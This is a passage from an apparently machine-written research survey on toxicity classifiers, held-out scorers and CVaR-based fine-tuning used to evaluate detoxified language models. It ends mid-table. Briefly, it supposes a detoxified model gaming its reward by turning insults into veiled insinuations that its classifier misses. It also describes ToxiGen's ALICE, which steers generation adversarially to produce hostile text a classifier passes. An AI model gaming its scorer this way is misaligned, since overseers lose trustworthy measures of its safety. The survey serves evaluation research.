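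*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found the same two weaknesses by comparing Perspective's scores with people's ratings of online comments. Of the comments that Perspective scored high and people scored low, 82% were profanity. Of those that Perspective scored low and people scored high, 39% were identity attacks, the largest group, followed by political attacks at 17%.

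### Whether Detoxify fails on the same texts

Piedras and colleagues did not test Detoxify, so we don't know whether it fails on the same SASS items. It very likely fails on the friendly swearing, given its documented tendency to score profanity as toxic. It may well miss the veiled remarks too, because it was trained on comments that Jigsaw's raters judged one at a time, but that is harder to predict.

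Swearing also misleads classifiers that have no known link to Jigsaw. GPT-3 flagged most of the harmless look-alikes. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight classifiers on 7,838 texts that language models had written and people had labelled as hateful or not. Perspective was right about 81.5% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful texts, 17% of which contained profanity, but only 46.3% of GPT-4's, 53% of which did. OpenAI's moderation endpoint had an F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) of 0.852 across all six language models but only 0.658 on GPT-4's texts.

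Some of those false alarms come from differing definitions, since a vulgar text can be rude without being hateful. The results still matter for detoxification, because Perspective, Detoxify and perhaps OpenAI's endpoint could all rate a language model as less toxic merely because it swears less.

Mentions of minority groups are another likely source of shared errors. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) describes how Perspective came to penalise them. Most comments in its training data that contained words for a race, religion or gender were toxic, so the classifier learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity. More careful raters would not have prevented this, because the comments were mostly labelled correctly. Any other classifier trained on the same comments could learn the same association.

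Detoxify's unbiased model may make this error less often than toxic-bert, because it was trained on data from a 2019 competition that Jigsaw designed to reduce this bias. Two classifiers trained on Jigsaw data therefore may not make the same error equally often. Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify's documentation still warns of bias against vulnerable minorities.

The evidence is more direct for slurs that LGBTQ people have reclaimed. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) collected tweets by non-binary users that contained such slurs in a non-derogatory sense and that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. They turned these tweets into 109 templates, put different slurs into them, and asked transgender and non-binary annotators whether the results were harmful. Because they selected tweets that Detoxify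 had scored highly, the dataset shows that Detoxify makes this error but not how often.

Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective also over-flags reclaimed slurs. Both classifiers therefore make this kind of error, though the evidence comes from different texts. The large language models that Dorn and colleagues tested also did badly, with an F1 score of at most 0.24 on texts that showed signs that a member of the group in question wrote them.

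According to the research that Hartmann and colleagues review, Perspective and academic classifiers also both flag African-American English too often. If a detoxified model had merely stopped writing in this dialect, testing it with a classifier trained on data other than Jigsaw's might not show that.

### Results on hate speech datasets

He et al. tested Perspective and two models that appear to be Detoxify's original and unbiased models on five human-labeled datasets. One of the datasets, HateCheck, consists of short test cases designed to reveal particular weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. The table gives F1 scores.

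| Dataset | Perspective | Original (BERT) | Unbiased (RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.775 |
| HateCheck | 0.784 | 0.670 | 0.671 |
| HateXplain | 0.703 | 0.657 | 0.648 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.669 | 0.581 | 0.581 |
| US election tweets | 0.506 | 0.488 | 0.425 |

The same datasets are easy or hard for all three classifiers. He and colleagues balanced each dataset between toxic and non-toxic texts, so a classifier that labeled every text toxic would score 0.67. On HateCheck, the two Detoxify models do no better than that. Perspective does better, partly because He and colleagues used whichever of its attributes worked best on each dataset.

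The two Detoxify models score within 0.01 of each other on four of the five datasets, although they have different base models and learned from different comments. Both sets of comments were rated using Jigsaw's approach. He and colleagues also tuned a single base model, T5, on one dataset and tested it on another. It scored 0.841 on HateCheck after tuning on HateCheck examples, but between 0.373 and 0.646 after tuning on the other datasets. These results suggest that the labelled examples influence a classifier's mistakes more than the base model does.

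However, two classifiers can have the same F1 score while misclassifying entirely different texts, so these overall HateCheck scores can't establish that the classifiers make the same errors.

The data needed to count shared errors directly already exist. Shen and colleagues ran Perspective and both Detoxify models on the same labelled texts. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, most of them built for research on toxicity and hate speech. Anyone could run Detoxify on the texts that have human labels, find those that Perspective misclassified, and count how many Detoxify also misclassified.

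### Choosing a scorer because it agrees with Perspective

Suau and colleagues chose s-nlp's RoBERTa because it had the highest kappa. They had no human labels for their texts, so they could not rank the candidates by accuracy. They also needed results that others could reproduce and compare with earlier work. A classifier that flags 6% or 88% of texts where Perspective flags 56% would not have served that purpose. A smaller improvement under another definition of toxicity would also have been hard to interpret.

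They also noted that Perspective might favour DExperts, since both rely on Jigsaw data, and they checked each candidate classifier's training data for overlap with their own. But the classifier they picked was trained on data from all three Jigsaw competitions. Their detoxification method, AURA, uses 2,500 comments from the 2018 competition to find the neurons that respond most to toxic text, and then weakens those neurons. The overlap they wanted to avoid therefore remains for both AURA and DExperts.

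Hartmann and colleagues argue against this kind of choice. (Pieter Delobelle is an author of both papers.) They want the grader to be independent of what it grades, and they argue that agreement with labels from Jigsaw's rating scheme shows only fidelity to that scheme. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Perspective misjudges 15 of 100 texts. A perfect classifier would agree with it on 85, while a near-copy that repeats 14 of the 15 errors and makes no others would agree on 99. Choosing by agreement would therefore favor the near-copy over the perfect classifier.

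Suau and colleagues also tested AURA on HONEST, a benchmark that counts hurtful completions using a fixed list of derogatory words and so does not depend on Jigsaw's ratings.

| Model | Toxicity probability, s-nlp's RoBERTa | HONEST |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 → 0.173 (down 54%) | 0.196 → 0.166 (down 15%) |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 → 0.180 (down 53%) | 0.246 → 0.153 (down 38%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 → 0.218 (down 42%) | 0.221 → 0.172 (down 22%) |

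AURA helped on both measures, but much less on HONEST. The two measures use different prompts and count different things, so the gap between them does not measure shared error, but it does mean that the larger figure should be reported with the smaller one.

Agreement with Perspective is a sensible criterion for continuing a series of Perspective results after the API closes, and s-nlp's classifier was the best of the seven for that. It is the wrong criterion for choosing a held-out scorer. Once two classifiers are detecting the same kind of text, further agreement between them is useful only if human labels confirm that both are right. By that standard, the OLID classifier may have been the more useful check on AURA, because it detects offensive language in general and was trained on labels from different annotators. Its threshold would need adjusting, though, since it flagged three-quarters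 of the texts.

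## Are ToxiGen-based classifiers and language model judges more independent?

Classifiers tuned on ToxiGen and large language models that judge a text by written instructions both come from outside Jigsaw, and both are now common scorers in work on language models. As far as anyone has reported, neither kind is trained directly on Jigsaw's ratings, but they often measure something other than rudeness.

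### How GPT-3 wrote ToxiGen

Hartvigsen et al. (2022) built *ToxiGen* to correct two faults in existing classifiers, which flagged harmless mentions of minorities and missed hostility that used no slurs. They blamed the training data, citing one collection of social media posts in which more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic. They therefore had GPT-3 write roughly equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements about each of 13 groups.

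To build ToxiGen, researchers gathered example sentences for each demographic group, taking harmless ones from blogs and news articles and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. To get more, they gave the examples to GPT-3, read its responses and added the best to the collection. Then, for each new statement, they gave GPT-3 a list of five random examples, each after a hyphen, with a bare hyphen at the end, and GPT-3 added a similar sixth sentence. This produced 260,012 statements.

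Another 14,174 came from a variant called ALICE, which puts a classifier in the generation loop. It scores each possible next token as

score = 0.5 × log p_GPT-3(token) + 0.5 × log p_classifier(wanted label)

The classifier was a version of HateBERT already tuned to detect offensive language. When the prompt is toxic, the target label is "harmless", so the search favours hostile sentences that the classifier passes; when the prompt is harmless, the target is "toxic", so it favours innocent sentences that the classifier flags. For example, if GPT-3 gives one token a probability of 0.20 and another 0.10, and the classifier's probability of "harmless" is 0.30 with the first and 0.90 with the second, averaging the natural logs of each pair gives scores of −1.41 and −1.20. The search therefore favours the second token, even though GPT-3 gives it a lower probability.

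With toxic prompts, ALICE steers decoding against a classifier, much as some detoxification methods do. When Hartvigsen and colleagues had people rate the text on a scale from 1 to 5, average toxicity was 2.97 with steering and 3.75 without it. But across toxic and harmless prompts together, the share of statements that the classifier, HateBERT, misjudged rose from 16.8% without steering to 26.4% with it.

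### Labels and human checks

ToxiGen labels each statement according to its prompt, so everything GPT-3 generated after a list of toxic examples is labeled toxic. People rated 8,960 of the training statements to check these labels.

| Prompt | Ordinary sampling | Classifier in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic examples: statements that people rated toxic | 58% | 67% |
| Harmless examples: statements that people rated harmless | 90% | 93% |

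By the raters' judgement, at least a third of the "toxic" labels are thus wrong or doubtful, compared with a tenth or less of the "harmless" ones. A classifier trained on these labels may learn to flag statements about minorities that most readers would accept. On a separate test set of 792 statements, all three raters gave the same verdict only 55% of the time.

Hartvigsen and colleagues tuned HateBERT and a RoBERTa classifier on the prompt labels. The table shows each classifier's AUC before and after tuning. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

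| Test set | HateBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (written by people) | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (written by people) | 0.60 → 0.67 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Dynabench hate speech data (written by people) | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.49 → 0.54 |
| ToxiGen's own test set (written by GPT-3) | 0.57 → 0.96 | 0.57 → 0.93 |

Tuning improved the results on every set, but they are still poor on human writing. On the Dynabench sentences, which people wrote to fool a classifier, the tuned RoBERTa does little better than chance. The far higher figures on ToxiGen's own test set measure how well the classifiers recognise GPT-3's statements. The output of detoxified models is also machine-written, but a continuation of a web page may look nothing like an item in GPT-3's lists.

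The RoBERTa classifier that Hartvigsen and colleagues released is a different version, tuned on the 8,960 human-rated statements instead of the prompt labels. Its training labels are cleaner, but the AUCs in the table don't apply to it. A paper that uses "the ToxiGen classifier" should therefore specify which version.

### Hostility without swearing, and swearing without hostility

About 98% of ToxiGen's statements contain no profanity or slurs. One typical toxic statement suggests that Black people were bred for little besides sport and entertainment. Perspective often misses this kind of veiled hostility, and Detoxify may too. If a language model learned to replace slurs with insinuation, a ToxiGen classifier would have a better chance than either of detecting it.

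ToxiGen's statements are about minority groups, so a classifier would learn little from them about ordinary rudeness. HateBERT was also trained on Reddit posts and the RoBERTa classifier on tweets, which may make up for some of this. But the published tests mostly cover bias and hatred towards groups, so they don't show how well either classifier detects a plain insult.

Suppose that 80 of a model's 1,000 outputs contain swearing or insults not aimed at any group, and 20 others insinuate something hostile about a minority. Detoxification removes 60 of the 80. A classifier that detects only the rude outputs records a 75% fall, while one that detects only the insinuations records 20 both times, so the transfer ratio is zero. The text really is less rude, so the model has not gamed the reward. If training had instead turned 30 of the insults into insinuations, the second classifier's count would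 have risen from 20 to 50. A rise in a ToxiGen classifier's count is therefore a clearer warning than no change.

The two kinds of toxicity can differ widely in real outputs. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Luong, Le and colleagues, 2024) compared ToxiGen-style prompts with prompts from real chatbot conversations and scored the responses with Perspective. The table gives the scores out of 100 for the chat version of Llama 2 7B.

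| Prompts | Toxicity | Identity attack | Profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen-style | 11.8 | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| Real conversations | 23.0 | 8.0 | 15.8 |

The real prompts drew responses with about twice the toxicity score but slightly lower scores for identity attack. Profanity appears to account for most of the difference in toxicity. Removing it could halve a model's toxicity score without making the model any less hostile to minorities.

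### Two classifiers in one study

In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) used both Perspective and the ToxiGen RoBERTa classifier to test ways of making models less toxic. Self-debiasing is the most useful of their methods here because it relies on neither classifier. It puts a sentence before the prompt saying that the text to follow is toxic, finds which tokens this makes more likely, and suppresses them in the real output. The other method in the table puts a respectful instruction before the prompt. The figures are the percentages of toxic outputs before and after each method was applied.

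| Model and method | RealToxicityPrompts, scored by Perspective | Wikipedia openings, scored by ToxiGen | ToxiGen prompts, scored by ToxiGen | Prompts from Jigsaw comments, scored by ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, self-debiasing | 1.66 → 0.59 | 0.35 → 0.10 | 11.9 → 6.3 | 17.7 → 10.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, instruction | 1.66 → 2.15 | 0.35 → 0.64 | 11.9 → 12.2 | 17.7 → 18.2 |
| BlenderBot 3, self-debiasing | 2.18 → 2.82 | 0.57 → 1.60 | 19.3 → 17.9 | 29.0 → 26.0 |
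| BlenderBot 3, instruction | 2.18 → 1.66 | 0.57 → 0.40 | 19.3 → 17.7 | 29.0 → 21.3 |

For GPT-2 XL, self-debiasing cut the toxic share by 64% under Perspective and by 41% to 71% under the ToxiGen classifier. This is some of the better evidence that an improvement can show up across classifiers with different training data. Jigsaw still has a slight influence, though, because one of the self-debiasing sentences borrows the wording of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

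The instruction results are weaker evidence. Esiobu and colleagues chose the instructions that led to the least toxicity and bias when tested on some of the same benchmark prompts. If they measured toxicity and bias with the benchmark's usual classifiers, those classifiers were not held out.

For BlenderBot 3, a large chatbot from Meta, self-debiasing raised the toxicity rate under Perspective. Under the ToxiGen classifier, it lowered the rate in two of three columns but nearly tripled it in the third, which used Wikipedia openings. Changing the prompts was therefore enough to reverse the result, even with the same classifier. Some of the BlenderBot runs also used only a tenth of the prompts, which would leave about 43 of the 431 in the ToxiGen column. Only one classifier scored each set of outputs, so the effect of the classifier can't be separated from that of the prompts. Scoring every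 output with both classifiers would have made that possible.

Luong and colleagues used two classifiers in sequence instead. HateBERT first selected about 6,600 user prompts whose original replies it scored above 0.5. Five open models answered those prompts, and the 2,546 prompts that drew the highest Perspective scores became the benchmark. Perspective then graded the models under test. The classifiers don't check each other in this design, because Perspective never scored the replies that HateBERT missed, and it helped choose the prompts later used for its own grading. Perspective also graded the five models used in the selection, on prompts chosen partly because those models had answered them badly, so they may look worse than they should compared with ChatGPT and Gemini. Luong and colleagues cite the original HateBERT, not the version tuned on ToxiGen, so the name "HateBERT" alone doesn't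 identify which classifier was used, and neither does "Detoxify".

### How well language model judges agree with people

A language model judge takes a definition of toxicity and a text and returns a label or a score. A researcher can give it Jigsaw's definition without training it on Jigsaw's ratings, so it might provide an independent check on the same concept.

Recent language model judges often agree well with people. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), GPT-4o-mini matched human verdicts on 93% of 400 model responses. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared judges with a trained toxicity classifier on rewritten sentences in nine languages, and the classifier beat every judge only in Chinese. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini reached a kappa of 0.72 with human labels on online posts, the best of the detectors tested. The judges in that study received its full definition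 of toxicity and its rules for borderline cases, which helps explain the result.

The most relevant test used machine-written text. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini relabel the HateBench texts. It agreed with the human labels on 86.4% of them. It labeled 748 harmless texts hateful but only 270 hateful texts harmless. Its F1 score was 0.865, almost identical to the 0.864 that Shen and colleagues had reported for TweetHate, a far smaller classifier trained on tweets.

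The judge's errors also varied by group. Its F1 was 0.96 for texts about Christians, but about 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for those about Black people. If detoxification changes how often a model mentions each group, the judge's error rate changes too, and part of the measured improvement could come from that change in error rate.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared language model judges' ratings of toxicity and sentiment with human ratings. Of 240 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale, 67% gave ratings that differed significantly from the human ones. More detailed prompts noticeably changed the toxicity results. Perspective and Detoxify did worse than the judges, rating texts well below the human ratings, by 0.82 and 1.03 points respectively. The comparison may be unfair to the classifiers, since their scores don't measure severity,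 which rating scales usually do. Averaging the ratings of three judges built on different models reduced the deviation from human toxicity ratings by 35%.

A prompt can also reintroduce the errors that a new scorer was meant to avoid. *CARE* (2026) asks judges to rate Civil Comments from 0 to 9, and tells them to focus on the literal wording, penalise extreme vulgarity, and give 4 for "coarse language". A judge that followed these instructions would probably penalise a friendly remark that contains a swear word, much as Perspective does. That error would come from the researcher's prompt, regardless of the judge's training data.

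### Whether the judges are independent

Nobody outside the companies that develop the leading models can check whether those models were trained on Jigsaw's public data. The models may also have been trained on the datasets used to test them as judges. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the English part of HateCheck was 98.7%, for example, but HateCheck has been public since 2021.

ToxiGen gives a stronger reason for suspicion. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct separated the dataset's toxic and harmless statements with an AUC of 0.995 and missed none of the toxic ones. People accepted only 58% to 67% of the toxic labels based on the prompts, so if Zhang and colleagues used those labels, the model agreed with them more than people did. The sample may have been unusually clean, or the model may have seen the dataset before. The base model wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless statements,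 compared with 1% for the instruction-tuned model. Part of what the tuned model treats as toxic may therefore come from Meta's tuning data, though tuning may also just have made it better at following the question.

Guard models have clearer origins, and several are related. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Nvidia tuned its Aegis guard models from Meta's Llama Guard, and the classifier for HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, was trained on GPT-4's labels. A panel of GPT-4, the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard and Aegis therefore draws on closer to two sources of judgement than four. Guard models also cover a narrower range of content than Perspective. *AprielGuard* (2025) lists four categories for ShieldGemma: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Swearing that isn't aimed at anyone fits none of them.

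A guard may also be related to the model it grades. Llama Guard 3 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1-8B, which several detoxification studies use. If the base model never learned that some phrase is an insult, both the detoxified model and the guard could fail to recognize it. Grading Llama models with ShieldGemma and Gemma models with Llama Guard avoids the most obvious overlap.

Becker and colleagues found signs that a classifier can rank higher when a model from the same developer labels the test texts. On the original HateBench texts, which people had labelled, TweetHate had the highest F1 score, at 0.844, and OpenAI's current moderation model had 0.838. On a new set labelled by GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's moderation model came first on every measure, so a study that used GPT-5-mini as the judge would have chosen it over TweetHate. They think this probably reflects the shared use of OpenAI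 models, but the result doesn't prove it because the texts changed as well as the labels.

### Similar errors from different data

Even scorers with no known link can fail on the same text. Shen and colleagues replaced each word in 1,000 texts in turn and measured how much the scores changed. "Gay" was the most influential word for Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and TweetHate. Many texts in the set attack gay people, so the word's influence isn't itself an error, but it can easily lead all three to make the same one. When Becker and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to maximise its overall F1 score, every classifier except one wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people. Perspective flagged 508 harmless texts and 87 hateful ones. The problem disappeared with the original study's thresholds, so a poorly chosen threshold can give unrelated classifiers the same bias.

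Results on GPT-4's texts, with their frequent harmless swearing, were more mixed. The table shows F1 scores from Shen and colleagues.

| Classifier | Training data | GPT-3.5's texts | GPT-4's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Jigsaw | 0.878 | 0.621 |
| Detoxify original (toxic-bert) | Jigsaw | 0.782 | 0.598 |
| HSBERT | Tweets | 0.813 | 0.606 |
| BERT-HateXplain | HateXplain | 0.773 | 0.613 |
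| Dynabench classifier | Sentences written to fool classifiers | 0.844 | 0.710 |
| TweetHate | Several sets of tweets | 0.840 | 0.824 |

As far as is known, HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain were not trained on Jigsaw data, but they still did about as badly as Perspective on GPT-4's texts. TweetHate lost almost no accuracy. GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human labels on 16.7% of GPT-4's texts, compared with 6.2% of GPT-3.5's, so GPT-4's texts were also harder for the language model judge. Ambiguity is unlikely to be the reason, because the human labellers agreed with each other almost perfectly on GPT-4's texts. A classifier trained on different data may make different errors, but only a test on texts that the training scorer misclassifies can show whether it does.

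### Choosing between independence and a common definition

| Scorer | Source of its labels | What it detects | Known or likely errors | Can others repeat the scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Jigsaw's raters | Rudeness in general | Flags friendly swearing; may miss veiled hostility | Yes, if the paper names the model |
| ToxiGen classifiers | GPT-3's prompts, or people's ratings of its statements | Hostility to minority groups | Weak on human writing; little training on ordinary insults | Yes, if the paper names the version |
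| TweetHate | Labelled tweets | Hate speech | Misses about a fifth of hateful machine-written texts | Yes |
| Guard models | Human raters or other models | Breaches of a written policy | May share gaps with a related language model | Yes, with the policy text |
| Closed language model judges | Unpublished | Whatever the prompt defines | Flag too much harmless text; accuracy varies by group | Only while the provider keeps the same model |
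| Open-weight judges | Mostly unpublished | Whatever the prompt defines | Depend on the model and prompt | Yes, with the prompt |

The classifiers most clearly separate from Jigsaw mostly detect hatred of groups, while those that detect general rudeness mostly learned to do so from labels by Jigsaw's raters. A researcher who avoids Jigsaw's data therefore usually ends up using a different definition of toxicity too, which makes a small improvement hard to interpret. The OLID classifier is a partial exception.

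A language model judge prompted with Jigsaw's definition comes closest to offering both, but it shares that definition's faults, just as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel shared the training rubric's faults. Researchers could see how much the result depends on the wording by running the judge once with Jigsaw's definition and once with an open question about whether the text would offend or demean anyone. They could also check whether the judge's errors are independent of Perspective's by counting the errors the two share on HateBench's labelled texts, as they could for Detoxify.

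## Does a second classifier help with the rarest and worst outputs?

If 999 of a model's 1,000 outputs are polite, the remaining one can still do harm, but it will hardly change the average toxicity score. Some training methods therefore concentrate on the worst outputs. The classifier has more influence in these methods because its scores determine which outputs count as the worst as well as how bad they are.

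### Training on the worst outputs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure common in finance, is the mean reward over the worst fraction α of outputs:

CVaR(α) = average of R over outputs with R ≤ q

where R is the reward and q is the level that a fraction α of the rewards fall at or below. Suppose the reward is minus the toxicity score, and ten outputs score 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90. The mean reward is −0.19. With α at 0.2, CVaR is the mean of the two worst rewards, −0.75. Another model whose ten outputs all score 0.20 has a slightly worse mean, −0.20, but a far better CVaR, also −0.20. Training on the mean would favour the first model, and training on CVaR the second.

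*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the usual way of training a language model on a learned reward. For toxicity, the reward came from toxic-bert. Training started with a GPT-2 already tuned on non-toxic text, which continued 128 prompts in each round. For the first 30 rounds, the model learned from all 128 continuations so that it saw enough good ones. The method then dropped steadily more of the best-scoring continuations. In the run on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, the model learned from the worst 77 by round 152, and from only the worst 26 after round 274 of 288.

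The table gives average scores on difficult prompts, where higher means less toxic.

| Model | Openings of Jigsaw comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| GPT-2 tuned on non-toxic text | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Quark | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | 2.06 | 2.83 |

Risk-averse training beat ordinary RLHF by more than the scores varied across three training runs. The scores appear to be toxic-bert's raw output with the sign reversed. If so, the improvement from 1.69 to 2.06 corresponds to a fall in toxicity from about 0.16 to 0.11 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

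These figures are less informative about the worst outputs than the method's name suggests. Chaudhary and colleagues' "tail" is a set of prompts with low scores, not the worst continuations, so one appalling continuation among a hundred harmless ones would barely change the average. Their stated cutoff for a difficult prompt is a score of +5, which would be a toxicity of only 0.007, so the group may include many harmless prompts. In a single run on RealToxicityPrompts, risk-averse training improved on ordinary RLHF by 0.39 on difficult prompts and by 0.29 on all prompts, so much of its benefit was not specific to the tail.

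They also trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, but only to write positive film reviews. On the most negative review openings, its sentiment score was −1.51 with ordinary RLHF and −1.11 with the risk-averse version. This doesn't show whether the toxicity results hold for a larger model.

### One model for many levels of risk

Risk-averse RLHF needs a separate training run for each α. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model that takes α as an input, so a user can adjust the level of caution after training. The model has five small sets of adjustments to its attention layers, and a small network converts α into a weight for each set. Training used α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the main tests used values in between.

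Instead of sorting outputs and discarding the best, the method learns a threshold η for each prompt and α, using an equivalent formula:

CVaR(α) = the largest value, over all η, of η − (1/α) × average of max(η − R, 0)

In the ten-output example, the best threshold is −0.60. Only the output with a reward of −0.90 falls below it, by 0.30, so the average shortfall over all ten is 0.03. The formula gives −0.60 − 0.03/0.2 = −0.75, as before.

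Liu and colleagues also measured the tail differently, by drawing 64 responses to each prompt and averaging the lowest α × 64 rewards. They rounded that count up, so an α of 0.2 covers the worst 13 responses. The table shows average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts for Pythia-70M, a small open model.

| Model | Worst 20% of responses | Worst 80% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.460 | 0.400 |
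| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.9 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.086 |
| Risk-conditioned | 0.105 | 0.083 |

The two risk-averse models look almost equally toxic on the worst 80% of responses, but on the worst 20% one is nearly three times as toxic as the other. Averaging over most responses would have hidden this difference. The risk-conditioned model matched the best separately trained one, and results for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model were similar.

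However, the original model's responses were fairly toxic throughout. The worst fifth averaged 0.46, and the next three-fifths must have averaged 0.38. The results therefore do not show how well the method works on a model whose outputs are nearly always harmless but occasionally very toxic.

### The scorers behind these results

Chaudhary and colleagues used toxic-bert both as the reward and to grade the trained models, and reported no second toxicity scorer. Their other measures covered fluency and variety. The comparison with Quark is a partial exception, because Quark was trained on Perspective scores, so toxic-bert was a held-out scorer for it. On RealToxicityPrompts, Quark did as well as ordinary RLHF, which was trained on toxic-bert scores. Quark's improvement therefore probably didn't depend on errors peculiar to Perspective. But the Quark model was more than six times the size of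 the others, and both classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's ratings.

Liu and colleagues also used toxic-bert to train and evaluate their models, but they added a second scorer, Google's Gemma-4-31B, which rated responses for safety from 0 to 10. They then counted how often each model beat the risk-conditioned one. On RealToxicityPrompts, the original model won at most 2.4% of comparisons, while risk-averse models trained separately for each α won between 49% and 54%. Gemma ranked the methods much as toxic-bert did, so the improvement probably didn't come entirely from errors specific to toxic-bert. But the win rates don't show how bad each model's worst responses are by Gemma's scores.

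### Why the highest score overstates toxicity

Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest of 25 scores for each prompt, and that score tends to overestimate the continuation's true toxicity. Suppose all 25 continuations have a true toxicity of 0.20, and the scorer adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of s. The highest score then averages about 1.97s above the true value. If s is 0.05, the expected maximum is about 0.30 instead of 0.20.

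CVaR has the same problem. If all the outputs are equally toxic, the average score of the worst-scoring 20% in a large sample is about 1.40s too high. A larger sample doesn't remove this excess, because outputs that the scorer overrates are still more likely to be in that 20%.

Rescoring the chosen continuation with an independent scorer removes the excess in its score, because that scorer's errors did not influence the choice. The expected score is then the true value, 0.20. A related scorer removes only part of the excess. If the two scorers share 60% of their noise variance, the second score still averages about 0.26.

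Real continuations differ in toxicity, so the highest score partly reflects a more toxic text. In the earlier model with a shared error, the highest of 25 scores from the training classifier is 1.97 above the average. With the same shares as before, an unrelated classifier would score that text 0.98 above the average, or 50% as far, which matches its true toxicity. A related classifier would score it 1.57 above, or 80% as far.

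Taking maxima also makes overfitting harder to see. Suppose detoxification leaves true toxicity at 0.20 but makes the text more uniform, so that the scorer's noise falls from 0.05 to 0.02. The expected maximum drops from 0.30 to 0.24, and the model appears less toxic. The maximum of a held-out scorer's own scores can show the same false improvement if those scores also become less noisy, because errors specific to that scorer don't cancel out in maxima as they do in averages.

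Late in risk-averse RLHF, the model learns only from the continuations that the training scorer rates worst. These include harmless text that the scorer wrongly rates as toxic, but exclude veiled insults that it rates as safe. A different classifier is therefore most needed to check the excluded text.

### Rescoring and searching again

Researchers can use a held-out classifier to rescore only the outputs that the training classifier rated most toxic, or to score every output and find the highest scores. When they calculate expected maximum toxicity separately with each classifier, they use the second procedure, so the two maxima for a prompt may come from different outputs.

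The scores below are invented, for four continuations from one detoxified model.

| Continuation | Is it toxic? | Training scorer | Held-out scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly remark with a swear word | No | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Open insult | Yes | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Polite insinuation about a minority | Yes | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Remark about the weather | No | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The held-out scorer rescores only the friendly remark and gives it 0.30. This corrects a false alarm, but it makes the model look harmless when two of its four continuations are toxic. Rescoring the top two would catch the open insult but still miss the insinuation, because the training scorer ranked it near the bottom.

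A separate search by the held-out scorer finds the insinuation, which matters more for safety, but it also tends to select outputs that the scorer has rated too high. If the scorer had wrongly given the weather remark 0.90, the search would have returned that remark as the model's worst output. A third scorer or a human reader can correct this bias by rescoring the selected outputs, just as the held-out scorer does for the training scorer.

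It makes sense to run both procedures on the same outputs, because rescoring estimates how toxic the outputs that the training scorer rated worst are, while a separate search looks for toxicity that it missed. Neither procedure finds an insinuation that both classifiers rate as safe, as Perspective and Detoxify might.

### Checking what a filter lets through

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for limiting toxic text that a classifier accepts. An inexpensive classifier filters a model's responses, and a trusted scorer, ideally people, rates them. For each prompt, the method records the worst trusted rating among the responses the filter accepts. It picks the loosest filter threshold that keeps the CVaR of these ratings within a chosen limit, with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds even if the filter is poor,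 because the method then sets a stricter threshold.

To test this without paying for human ratings, Chen and colleagues used the original Detoxify model as the trusted scorer and retrained Detoxify on a biased selection of Jigsaw comments to make the filter. Llama 2 7B generated 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using 60% of the prompts, and the average risk on the other 40% stayed within the limit.

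The weakest filter's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57 with the trusted scorer's, and fewer of them were high. Judging the model by that filter's worst scores would therefore have made it look safer than judging it by the trusted scorer's. With a filter whose correlation was 0.78, the model needed fewer attempts to produce an acceptable response.

Both scorers were versions of Detoxify, so the experiment shows that the method can control one scorer's ratings using another's, but not that it controls toxicity as people see it. The guarantee also covers only prompts like those used to set the threshold. The same procedure would measure the toxic outputs that rescoring misses if it used human ratings or a trusted scorer built from other data.

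### How rare an output a test can rule out

Even a perfect classifier can't find toxic outputs that the model didn't produce during the test. If the true rate of toxic outputs is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after a test with no toxic outputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/n.

| Outputs tested, none toxic | Highest rate still plausible | Toxic outputs per million at that rate |
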